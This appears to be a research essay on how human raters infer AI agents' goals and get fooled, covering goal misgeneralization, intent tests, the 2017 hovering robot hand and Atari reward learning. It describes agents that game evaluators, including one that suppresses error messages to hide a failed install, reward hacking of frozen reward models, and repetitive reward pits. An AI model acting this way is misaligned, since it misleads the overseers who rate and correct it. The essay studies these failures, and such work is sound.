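It also doesn't follow that the children thought a failed attempt was as good as a success, because a child who finishes the job may well have noticed that the adult didn't.

The softmax theory is worse than toddlers at inferring a goal from a failed attempt. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a maze game in which an agent is trying to reach one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't think ahead may use its key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second, with the gem permanently out of reach.

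The softmax agent sometimes takes careless steps, but it knows the consequences of every step in advance, so it would hardly ever waste the key if it wanted the gem behind the two doors. A model built on this agent therefore treats the wasted key as evidence that the agent wanted something else. Suppose that, under this model, the agent would open the first door 1% of the time if it wanted that gem and 5% of the time if it wanted another. Seeing it open the door then multiplies the odds in favor of the other gem by five. Now suppose the observer allows that the agent may be short-sighted, and would open the door 50% of the time if it wanted the gem behind the two doors. If the 5% figure stays the same, seeing it open the door multiplies the odds in favor of that gem by ten.

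Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace the all-knowing agent with one that plans a limited number of steps, carries them out and plans again. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal on ten paths, six of them flawed. The new model's estimates correlated with their guesses at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model.

A later, larger study, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), analysed the guesses of 18 people on 16 paths through the gem maze. On one path, the agent wasted its key on the way to a red gem. People named the red gem as soon as the agent opened the first door, although the agent could no longer get it. The softmax model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key. In a second task, an agent stacked lettered blocks into words. When it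 spelled "paer", people correctly guessed "pear", while the softmax model gave more probability to words such as "reap", which would have taken fewer moves to fix. The full model, which allows for confused goals, short-sighted plans and slips of the hand, had correlations with people's guesses of 0.87 and 0.86 in the two tasks.

After each of the last two animations, participants also said whether the agent had made a mistake. They never reported one that wasn't there, but they noticed only 81% of real mistakes in the gem maze and 70% in the word task. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. A rater could therefore correctly see what the agent is after, miss the error, and assume that nothing went wrong, which is one way the mistaken-result account could be right. The figures probably overstate the danger, because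 many of the mistakes were small and the agent later corrected them, and because participants earned money for guessing the goal but not for spotting errors.

### Watching an agent that is still learning

Alanqary and colleagues' agents made the sort of mistakes people make. An agent in training makes stranger mistakes because it often tries actions at random to find out what they do, which engineers call exploration. An observer who uses the softmax theory would take this agent for one with a very low β, whose steps fit every goal about equally well.

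Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) began *Can You See How I Learn?* by interviewing nine people who watched such an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into the holes. A common inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The mistake is understandable because an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also has to avoid the holes, and its path fits both goals.

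In a second study, 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of training, and wrote 816 answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. The questions may have encouraged some of these answers, since "What goals do you think the robot has?" implies that it has some.

*Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examined these 816 answers and found that observers often mistook exploration for randomness or "goallessness", or concluded that the robot wasn't learning at all. Such a rater may mark down an agent just when it is learning something useful. The paper also reports that people "seem to equate visible task success with learning", which suggests that visible results influence their judgments considerably. Yet one participant wrote that "an accidental movement reached the goal", and gave the robot no credit for a success that looked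 unplanned. However, these people were judging whether a robot had learned, and might have answered differently if asked which clip was better.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A trained agent can also mislead observers by looking more purposeful than it is, or by seeming to pursue a goal other than its real one. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to collect a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on many different levels of the game. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and collecting it was the only way to earn reward. The agent became good at collecting it, and anyone watching would have said it was after the coin.

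The team then put the coin in other places. The agent had learned to go right, so it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

Bayes' rule shows why watching the training levels for longer would not have helped. When the coin is at the right-hand end, every step towards the coin is also a step towards the end. Both goals give each step the same probability, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. An observer who starts 90% sure that the agent wants the coin, because that is the point of the game, will still be 90% sure after a thousand levels.

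"Go right" is only the best of several descriptions of the agent's goal. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. These estimates fit the wall being the goal, but the agent's movements did not, so there may be no single goal for an observer to identify.

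The problem also occurs in tasks without coins. The same team trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. Another agent earned reward for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use.

CoinRun involved no raters, so it isn't an example of raters rewarding apparent intent. The game rewarded the agent only for getting coins. A person who judged the training levels strictly by results would also have approved of the agent, because it kept getting the coin. Judging by outcomes keeps a rater from being impressed by a failed attempt, but it doesn't help here, because the difference between the two goals only shows up on levels the rater hasn't seen.

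More varied training helps agents learn to pursue the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going after it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning on the altered levels also went for the coin, although it received no reward information there.

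Langosco and colleagues define the problem using a form of inverse planning, asking whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing *some* goal or for a device following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, the same as one that found the goal in its new position. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7%. The method can detect purpose in an agent that fails its task completely, much as human observers can.

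### Testing intent by changing the world

If an observer can't tell by watching which of two goals an agent has, an experimenter can change the situation so that the two goals lead to different actions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define intent in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, provided that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

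The definition also separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he did intend to get the money. Ward and colleagues also want a definition of intent that doesn't depend on success, and theirs relies on what the agent believes its action could cause.

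Since nobody can look up an AI agent's beliefs and preferences, the practical version of the test uses behaviour. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent does something different. Ward and colleagues apply this to the two CoinRun agents, which an observer could not have told apart on the original levels. When they place the coin right in front of the standard agent, it still carries on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, so it passes the test.

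They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept going when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" and did not intend to make them say "apple".

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, the test, read naively, implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, or that the mention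 may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

The test also assumes that the agent adapts sensibly to whatever the experimenter changes. If someone puts a block into a robot's gripper and the arm keeps reaching for where the block used to be, the robot may never have been trying to get the block. Or it may have been trying to, but be unable to handle a situation it never encountered in training.

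Raters who only watch recordings cannot run such a test, but a developer could run it for them by recording the same policy with the block in its usual place and again with the block somewhere else, then showing them both clips. If the arm still reaches for the usual place, raters could tell that it isn't aiming for the block. If it follows the block, they could be more confident that the block is its goal, although it might still never pick the block up.

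## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

On a single camera, a robot hand holding a ball can look the same as one that is merely between the ball and the camera, so a rater choosing between short clips may credit the robot with a grasp that never happened. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp but wasn't one. The team wrote that they addressed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth.

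OpenAI's published account consists of a few sentences and an animation. It omits the number of raters and comparisons, how often raters chose the hovering hand, and how well the robot grasped things once the lines were added. The accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues does not report the experiment. Its eight simulated robotics tasks involve walking, swimming, balancing and pointing. In the one closest to grasping, an arm has to bring a green dot near a red one.

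Other researchers have since retold the story with more detail. In a blog post about their work on partial observability, Lang and colleagues write that the rater saw the hand from only one angle. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, add that raters sometimes believed the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it. None of these researchers wrote the 2017 announcement, and they cite only that announcement for the case, so the extra details may come from watching the animation.

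We don't know who the raters were either. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to rate the standard tasks but rated new behaviours, such as the backflip, themselves. If they treated grasping as a new behaviour, the researchers who built the system may have been the raters who preferred the hovering hand.

In the task where a robot balances a pendulum, the pendulum sometimes left the screen, so the instructions told contractors to expect many "can't tells". A hovering hand is harder to catch because everything seems to be in view, and a rater who thinks they see a grasp has no reason to press "can't tell". Contractors also spent only three to five seconds on the average pair.

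The robot need not have had any notion of a camera or a viewer, although OpenAI wrote that agents like this one "trick the evaluators". An untrained arm will sometimes end up in front of the object by chance, and if raters prefer those clips, training sends it there more often. In the published robotics tasks, the reward model used measurements such as positions and speeds, not video. If the grasping run used the same setup, the reward model may have received the hand's true position. It would still have learned to reward the wrong position, because its labels came from people who saw only the video.

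The natural reading is that these raters wanted a grasp and thought they saw one, which is the mistaken-result account. The white lines fit that account because they changed only what raters could see. They also fit the apparent-intent account, because they would have shown the hand stopping short of the object. That would have made the movement look less like an attempt to grasp, and raters who credit apparent intent might have marked it down for that reason. OpenAI did not report asking the raters what they thought had happened.

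### The return that raters believe in

Lang and colleagues cite the robot hand as an early case of raters misreading what they saw, and their model of a rater who judges by expected reward applies to it too. Call the total reward of a recording its return, G. The return that the rater believes in is an average over everything that might have produced the same view:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s)) \, G(s')$$

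Here, s is what actually happened, o(s) is what the rater saw of it, and B is the probability the rater assigns to each possibility s′. Standard training favours the policy with the highest average G<sub>obs</sub>, which may not be the one with the highest average G.

The rater can err in two directions. The *overestimation error* of a recording is the amount by which G<sub>obs</sub> exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with the best one available:

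- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the policy more than they overestimate the best one, and it looks better to them than the best one does.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy less than they underestimate the best one, but it achieves less.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student instead spends the full hour proving how much work they did, the advisor is better informed but the hour is less useful.

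Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. Despite the word "deceptive", the definitions don't mention any aim on the agent's part, so a hovering hand can meet them by accident.

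### Hiding an error message

The full version of their software example shows how much the rating depends on the rater's suspicions. An agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the graphics card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts another point (the paper leaves the size of this penalty open and calls it r). Success always leaves a message in the log, so if the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure.

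Suppose the installation works half the time. An open attempt is worth 11 points if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, an average of 3.5. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 11 or −5, an average of 3, so the open attempt is better. Now suppose the rater sees a log that mentions only the driver and thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The rater values this log at −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. That is still better than the −4 for a visible failure. This deceptive inflation makes the policy that hides errors look to the rater as if it is worth 4.5 points on average, so training favours it over the honest one.

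Hiding errors looks better to the rater whenever the rater's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, training favours honesty only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues ran the example with a simulated rater, and the agent's behaviour switched at the threshold they had calculated.

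Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should install the driver and stop, which earns 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that choice at −4.4 instead. The rater correctly values an open attempt at its average of −2.5, because its failures are visible. Training therefore favours the open attempt. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 points on average compared with stopping.

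The rater in this example wrongly thinks that the agent may not have tried, but never mistakes a failure for a success. Giving credit for effort would therefore change the rater's scores. Suppose the installation works half the time and a known attempt earns some points for effort. A silent log earns half as many, because the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent tried. If a known attempt earns more than 4 points for effort, the visible failure scores higher than the silent log, and training favours honesty. But credit for effort would also encourage attempts that have little chance of success.

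In a second example from the same paper, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, an add-on called NumPy. If the NumPy installation succeeds, the log shows nothing, and if it fails, the log shows a message. The agent can also print a long log to prove that the installation worked, but the user would rather not see it. Suppose success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, the long log loses 1 and the installation works half the time. The best policy is to install NumPy without the long log. If the rater is more than 30% confident that silence means success, training favours not installing NumPy. Below 30%, it favours printing the long log. Training never leads to the quiet installation, however much the rater trusts silence, because an agent that skips NumPy leaves the same silent log without risking a visible failure.

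### When ratings can still reveal the reward

These failures arise because the standard method assumes that the rater's judgement is based on everything that happened. Lang and colleagues ask whether developers could work back from the ratings to what the rater values if they knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each recording.

The developers can work out from the ratings the average return of all the events that the rater thinks might have produced each view, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. If only one set of returns fits all those averages, the developers can recover the true returns. If several sets fit, even unlimited comparisons cannot show which is right.

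In the CUDA example, several sets of values fit the same ratings. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the message at 11 points. Both kinds of success might be worth 11, or an ordinary success might be worth 1 and a success with errors suppressed 21. The ratings would be identical because both sets average 11, but an agent trained on the second set would suppress errors every time.

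In the NumPy example, only one set of values fits. A silent log could mean that the agent stopped after Python or that it installed NumPy quietly. But other recordings with unambiguous logs determine the value of stopping after Python. Developers can use that value and the average to calculate the value of the quiet installation.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. The standard method never found the best policy. A method that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three versions, although the team attributed one of these successes to luck because several sets of returns still fitted the ratings. In the fourth version, the agent kept hiding errors. The team also proved that if only one set of returns fits the ratings, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the returns.

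The robot hand resembles the CUDA example if every clip ends with the hand covering the ball. Developers can then learn from the ratings only the average value of holding the ball and hovering in front of it. The case is more like the NumPy example if some clips show the hand lifting the ball into plain view. Developers could use those clips to learn the value of holding, then work out the value of hovering from the average.

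This still assumes that someone knows the probability the rater assigns to every possible course of events. People don't form beliefs in that much detail, and Lang and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic. They suggest it would be better to start by modeling what people believe about the few features that matter to them.

### Giving credit to the grasp that raters thought they saw

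Lang and Forré develop this suggestion and use the robot hand to explain it. If we know the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can treat a positive rating as a vote for grasping rather than for what the hand was actually doing.

In their theory, a rater scores a clip by adding up the values of its features, each multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. Suppose the rater cares about two features, whether the hand is holding the ball and whether it is visibly reaching for it. The rater sees the hovering hand, believes both features are present, and gives the clip 5 points. A developer can't tell from this score alone how much each feature is worth. But if the rater gives 1 point to another clip, in which the hand clearly reaches for the ball and misses, then reaching must be worth 1 point and holding 4. If the developer knows that the hovering hand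 was not holding anything, they can correct its score to 1 and give 5 points only for a real grasp.

The correction works only if raters recognise each feature at least some of the time. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who judges computer code and misses a security flaw in one program. If the rater notices no such flaw in any other program, we cannot infer from the ratings that the rater dislikes these flaws, and the learned reward may even be higher for code that has them. Adding one program in which the rater notices a flaw solves the problem, even though the rater still misses the first one.

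One objection to using the method on a simulated hand is that the developer needs a record of whether the hand was really holding the ball, and could simply use that record to reward the robot for holding it. The method is more useful where a developer can measure the features but doesn't know how much people care about each one.

Nobody has a complete list of what a rater cares about, but the developer doesn't need one. Lang and Forré also prove that the developer's model of the rater can be larger than necessary, provided that it can represent every combination of values and beliefs that the true model can and that the ratings still determine a single answer. They propose building such a model from a large general-purpose AI model, whose internal features may include the ones people use. The paper is theoretical, and they did not test the proposal on raters or robots.

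### Seeing a contact that was not shown

The explanation so far has been the camera's view, but people may also fill gaps in what they see. A rater who thinks the hand is reaching for the ball may believe they saw it grasp the ball.

*Event completion* (Strickland and Keil, 2011) tested whether people remember seeing a moment that was missing from a video. Strickland and Keil showed 58 people six videos, each about 30 seconds long, of someone launching an object, for example by kicking a ball, throwing a card or putting a golf ball. Half of each person's videos were missing the moment of contact or release, a gap of just over a third of a second. One group then saw the object fly away. A second group saw something irrelevant instead, such as a person walking. A third saw the first group's footage with its segments in reverse order. Afterwards, everyone looked at still pictures and said whether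 each had appeared in the video.

People who had seen the object fly away said they had seen the missing contact 74% of the time, compared with 51% for the group that saw irrelevant footage and 47% for the group that saw the reversed segments. A second experiment, with new videos and another 58 people, found the same pattern at lower rates: 55%, 28% and 27%. The groups did about equally well on the other pictures, so the first group was not simply more inclined to say yes. The false memory also formed quickly. When the contact picture came first, about a second after the video ended, the rate of false reports was around 80% in both experiments.

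The effect does not require a person with a goal. In *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020) replaced the athletes with unfamiliar machinery, such as a bar that swings towards a ball. They showed the animations to 206 people. Of those who saw the ball continue and hit something, 71% on average falsely reported seeing the launch, compared with 38% of those who saw an unrelated ending. A third group saw the launch followed by an unrelated ending, and reported the launch 82% of the time. In further experiments, seeing the object continue along its path was enough to produce the effect.

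A simpler explanation involves neither goals nor causes. In *Object persistence explains event completion*, Boger and Strickland (2025) ran eight experiments in which 317 people watched two-second animations of a ball moving towards a soccer goal. The ball was present in both halves of the animation, in one half or in neither. People who had seen the ball in one half often thought it had been in the other half too. In the basic version, seeing it in one half raised false reports by 13 to 18 percentage points compared with animations that had no ball. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the players, made the ball jump about, ran the animation backwards, blocked the path with a wall or replaced the ball with a blue monkey's head. It disappeared when the test picture showed a different object from the one in the animation. Boger and Strickland conclude that seeing an object once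 creates a memory of it that spreads to the rest of the event.

This may explain why even the control groups in the 2011 study made so many false reports. It does not explain everything, because the group that saw the segments in reverse order also saw the ball in flight, yet reported the contact far less often than the first group. Boger and Strickland also asked whether a ball had been present, which is a different question from whether something had touched it. Causal order probably adds to an error that people would make to some extent anyway.

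Warning people does not prevent the error. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, told students that some clips from a soccer match lacked the moment when a player touched or released the ball, and asked them to watch for it. The 64 students in the first experiment still reported seeing the missing contact more often when the ball flew off afterwards than when something unrelated followed. They did so whether they pressed a key during the clip or answered at the end, and their confidence in these false reports was no lower than the other results would suggest. The same team had earlier found the effect in elite referees, players and novices, so experience doesn't seem to protect raters either.

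A second experiment, with 40 students, is more relevant to the robot hand. In half of the trials, a blank white screen replaced whatever came after the gap. If people fill gaps by predicting what will happen next, they should still have reported the contact, because the player was already about to kick. They reported it no more often than when an unrelated scene followed. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that people work backwards, inferring from a ball in flight that someone must have kicked it.

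A hand that hovers in front of a ball doesn't move it, so the rater has no such effect to work back from. A short clip that ends at this point is closer to the clip with the white screen, where people did not fill the gap. Event completion therefore explains the 2017 case poorly, at least as OpenAI described it. It would fit better if the hand had knocked the ball into the air off camera and the rater had inferred a grasp from the ball's movement.

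Goals could still have influenced the raters in other ways. They presumably knew that the robot's task was to grasp, so they had reason to expect a grasp before the clip began. They may also have misjudged the hand's position slightly in the direction of a sensible reach, as people did in Hudson and colleagues' study. But an ambiguous picture is enough to mislead a rater who sees no goals at all. Lang and Forré describe a simulation in which the "rater" was a program that could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost. (Language models can mislead human evaluators in writing too, where there is no motion to interpret.)

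### One camera or two

To see what a second view would change, suppose that holding the ball earns 10 points and anything else earns none. One robot always hovers in front of the ball and never touches it. Another tries clumsily to grasp it, succeeding 40% of the time and visibly failing the rest. A third does nothing.

With one camera, a successful grasp and a hovering hand look identical. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 70% chance that a hand covering the ball is holding it, so values that picture at 7 points. The hovering robot produces this picture every time, so it averages 7 points. The clumsy robot produces it only 40% of the time, so it averages 2.8. Now suppose a second camera is added at the side, and the rater thinks a grasp is 95% likely when the hand is holding the ball and 5% likely when it is hovering.

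| Robot | Actual value | Believed value, one camera | Believed value, two cameras | Two cameras, with 1 point for visibly trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hovers | 0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grasps clumsily | 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who compares single clips according to the Bradley–Terry formula prefers the hovering robot to the clumsy one about 80% of the time with one camera. With two cameras, the rater prefers the hovering robot about 37% of the time, mostly when the clumsy robot visibly fails.

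Making the rater more suspicious would not have had this effect. If the rater with one camera thought a grasp only 10% likely, the hovering robot would score 1 point and the clumsy one 0.4. The hovering robot scores higher at any level of trust above zero, because it produces the promising picture more often. The NumPy example has the same problem. The rater needs something that makes a real grasp look different from an apparent one, such as a second camera, OpenAI's white lines or a sensor in the robot's fingers.

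The last column adds a rater who gives 1 point to any robot that is visibly trying to get the ball. The second camera does not remove this point, because the rater gives it even when they know the hand is empty. Even with a perfect view, hovering would score 1 and doing nothing would score 0, so the rater would choose the hovering robot 73% of the time instead of 50%.

The extra point does little harm in this example because the clumsy robot is also trying, so it earns the point too and stays ahead. The hovering robot would overtake it only if raters gave hovering at least 3.3 more points for apparent effort than they gave clumsy grasping. That could happen if a steady hand looked purposeful and a fumbling one looked confused, but the difference would have to equal a third of the points for a successful grasp. The danger is greater early in training, when no robot can grasp yet.

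Researchers could measure this bonus by repeating the 2017 task with both views on the screen. They would ask raters whether the hand is holding the ball, then have them choose between a hovering hand and an idle one. Raters who say the hovering hand is empty but still prefer it may be rewarding the attempt, or they may think a hand near the ball is better placed to grasp it next. Putting a pane of glass between the hand and the ball would help separate these possibilities, because a hand pressing against the glass looks like it is trying but cannot reach the ball that way.

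## Game and playroom agents rewarded for visible progress

A rater watching Pong can see the whole playing field, with no robot hand blocking the view. If the rater still rewards something other than the result, one possible explanation is that they give credit for progress, such as when a paddle hits the ball without scoring or a character sets off in a new direction. Some agents trained on this kind of credit learn faster than agents trained on the real score, while others repeat the same step without getting closer to the goal.

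### Instructions to judge only the clip

Christiano and colleagues apparently wanted their contractors to ignore everything outside the clip. Their instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen". In the robot tasks, contractors had to judge the clips only by "events you actually witness in the clip", and in the Atari games, where clips lasted 1.7 seconds, only by the "actions" they witnessed. They also had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so they could give no credit for spare lives or a later level.

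The notes on individual tasks fit this rule less well. In one robot task, a cart balances two hinged poles, and if they fall, the cart "should try to swing them back up", which encourages raters to credit an attempt. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out coloured blocks. The notes list hitting the ball first and breaking the blocks second, although only the blocks score points. For Pong, they mention only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing your own. In any Atari game, a clip that shows the agent dying is "definitely bad".

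### What contractors rewarded in 2018

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, extended the work to nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a reward model. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning compared the clips, and were again told to judge only the visible outcome. They made 3,400 comparisons per game in one set of runs and 6,800 in another, which would take about nine hours at the paper's estimate of 750 an hour.

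For comparison, other agents learned from a synthetic rater, a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game. Agents trained by human raters did better than those trained by the program only in Beamrider. They did about equally well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring. Their agents sometimes gained reward by losing the ball, because the game then restarted with one that was easy to hit. If the reward model gives 1 point for a hit and subtracts 0.2 for a lost ball, an agent that lets a difficult ball go and hits the next one gains 0.8 points, even though in Pong it has given its opponent a point.

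In Montezuma's Revenge, a character explores an underground maze full of traps. The contractors punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Penalizing death isn't always harmful, since the synthetic rater also applied a small penalty when a game ended, in every game except Pong. But a character that stands still rarely dies, and if raters seldom see it find anything valuable, standing still may look like the best policy.

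Ibarz and colleagues also found that the human rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, though they don't report how many comparisons showed this preference. This feedback produced what they call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. They had thought it might help in games where points are hard to find.

Apparent intent does not fully explain these ratings. A paddle hitting a ball is a real event that the rater has seen correctly, so the mistaken-result account explains little here. If the contractors worked from the 2017 notes, those who rewarded hits in Breakout and punished deaths were also following instructions. Pong is the clearer departure, but hitting the ball is good play in almost any situation, and a 1.7-second clip will often end before anyone scores. Rewarding hits in Pong therefore fits the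 decision account at least as well as the intention account.

Raters' preference for exploring comes closest to a reward for apparent intent, because they can see where the agent is heading but may not see it find anything. But a rater who has played the game may know that a ladder leads to a key, and may be rewarding the result they expect rather than the attempt.

Some of the damage came from ordinary mistakes, as the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic rater err at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a consistent preference for hits does not. Still, the Pong agent trained on human labels improved significantly with more comparisons, so the extra labels evidently taught it something about winning too. The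 human results at the full label count come from one run per game, so small differences from the synthetic rater's results may be due to luck.

### When credit for progress helps

In the racing game Enduro, a driver earns points by passing other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so it gets little reward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their feedback outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's real score.

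Human raters probably beat the synthetic one in Beamrider for a similar reason, according to Ibarz and colleagues. Human raters also did better in 2017 with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, so they rewarded standing because of the instructions rather than their own taste.

A rater who judged only by score could not have guided the early Enduro agent, because two clips in which it passes no cars would tie. Giving credit for visible progress, which caused trouble in Pong, was useful here. One difference may be that contractors following the Enduro notes also had to mark an agent down when other cars passed it. An agent that closed in on a car and then fell back would lose some of the credit it had gained. In Pong, an agent could keep earning credit for hitting the ball without ever winning a point.

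### Rewarding the way there and charging for the way back

Engineers who write rewards by hand have known about this problem for decades. Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the bicycle went round in circles.

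Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 100 points. Riding 20 metres forward and 20 metres back earns 20 points per round, so after six rounds the bicycle has 120 points and is back where it started. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each round would earn nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its ordinary reward:

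$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes the agent value a reward slightly less for every step it has to wait. Now add up the extra reward over T steps, discounting each one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of all the states in between cancel. With γ below 1, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero over a long run, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. Every policy starts from the same state, so shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that well-known failures of shaping came from rewards that don't have this form.

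In the Atari games, Christiano's and Ibarz's reward models scored the last few frames on the screen, not the change from one moment to the next, and had no record of what the agent had already done. If raters like to see a character head for a certain corridor, the agent can collect the reward, wander back and collect it again. This would explain why agents kept repeating themselves, though nobody has shown that the reward pits arose this way. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' example could come to stand in the doorway forever in the same way.

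The theorem protects a reward that is already right, but it cannot help if the ratings are the only reward and the raters want the wrong thing. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the task's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make the shaping more effective. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards that could in principle change which policy is best.

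### Errors that more feedback corrects

A reward model can also go wrong when the rater has no odd preferences. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. This was reward hacking in the usual sense, since the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned few points.

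Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Both studies fixed this by continuing to ask raters for comparisons during training. Once an agent starts to use a loophole, raters see clips of it and can mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only when they had frozen the reward model.

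This remedy works if raters recognise the behaviour as bad when they see it. The contractors who favoured hits in Pong kept giving feedback throughout training, and their preference still did harm. Short clips make a reward pit hard to notice. In a 1.7-second clip, a character walking into the same corridor for the hundredth time looks like it is exploring, and contractors were instructed to ignore what came before. Longer clips, or a count of how often the agent has done the same thing, might have helped more than extra comparisons.

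### Drawing a curve of progress

Other researchers have asked raters to score progress directly. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people watch recordings of a real robot arm and draw a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close it was to finishing its task. A green zone at the top of the scale was reserved for moments when the robot had achieved the goal. Raters could move back and forth through a recording of up to 20 seconds, so they didn't have to guess how a movement ended.

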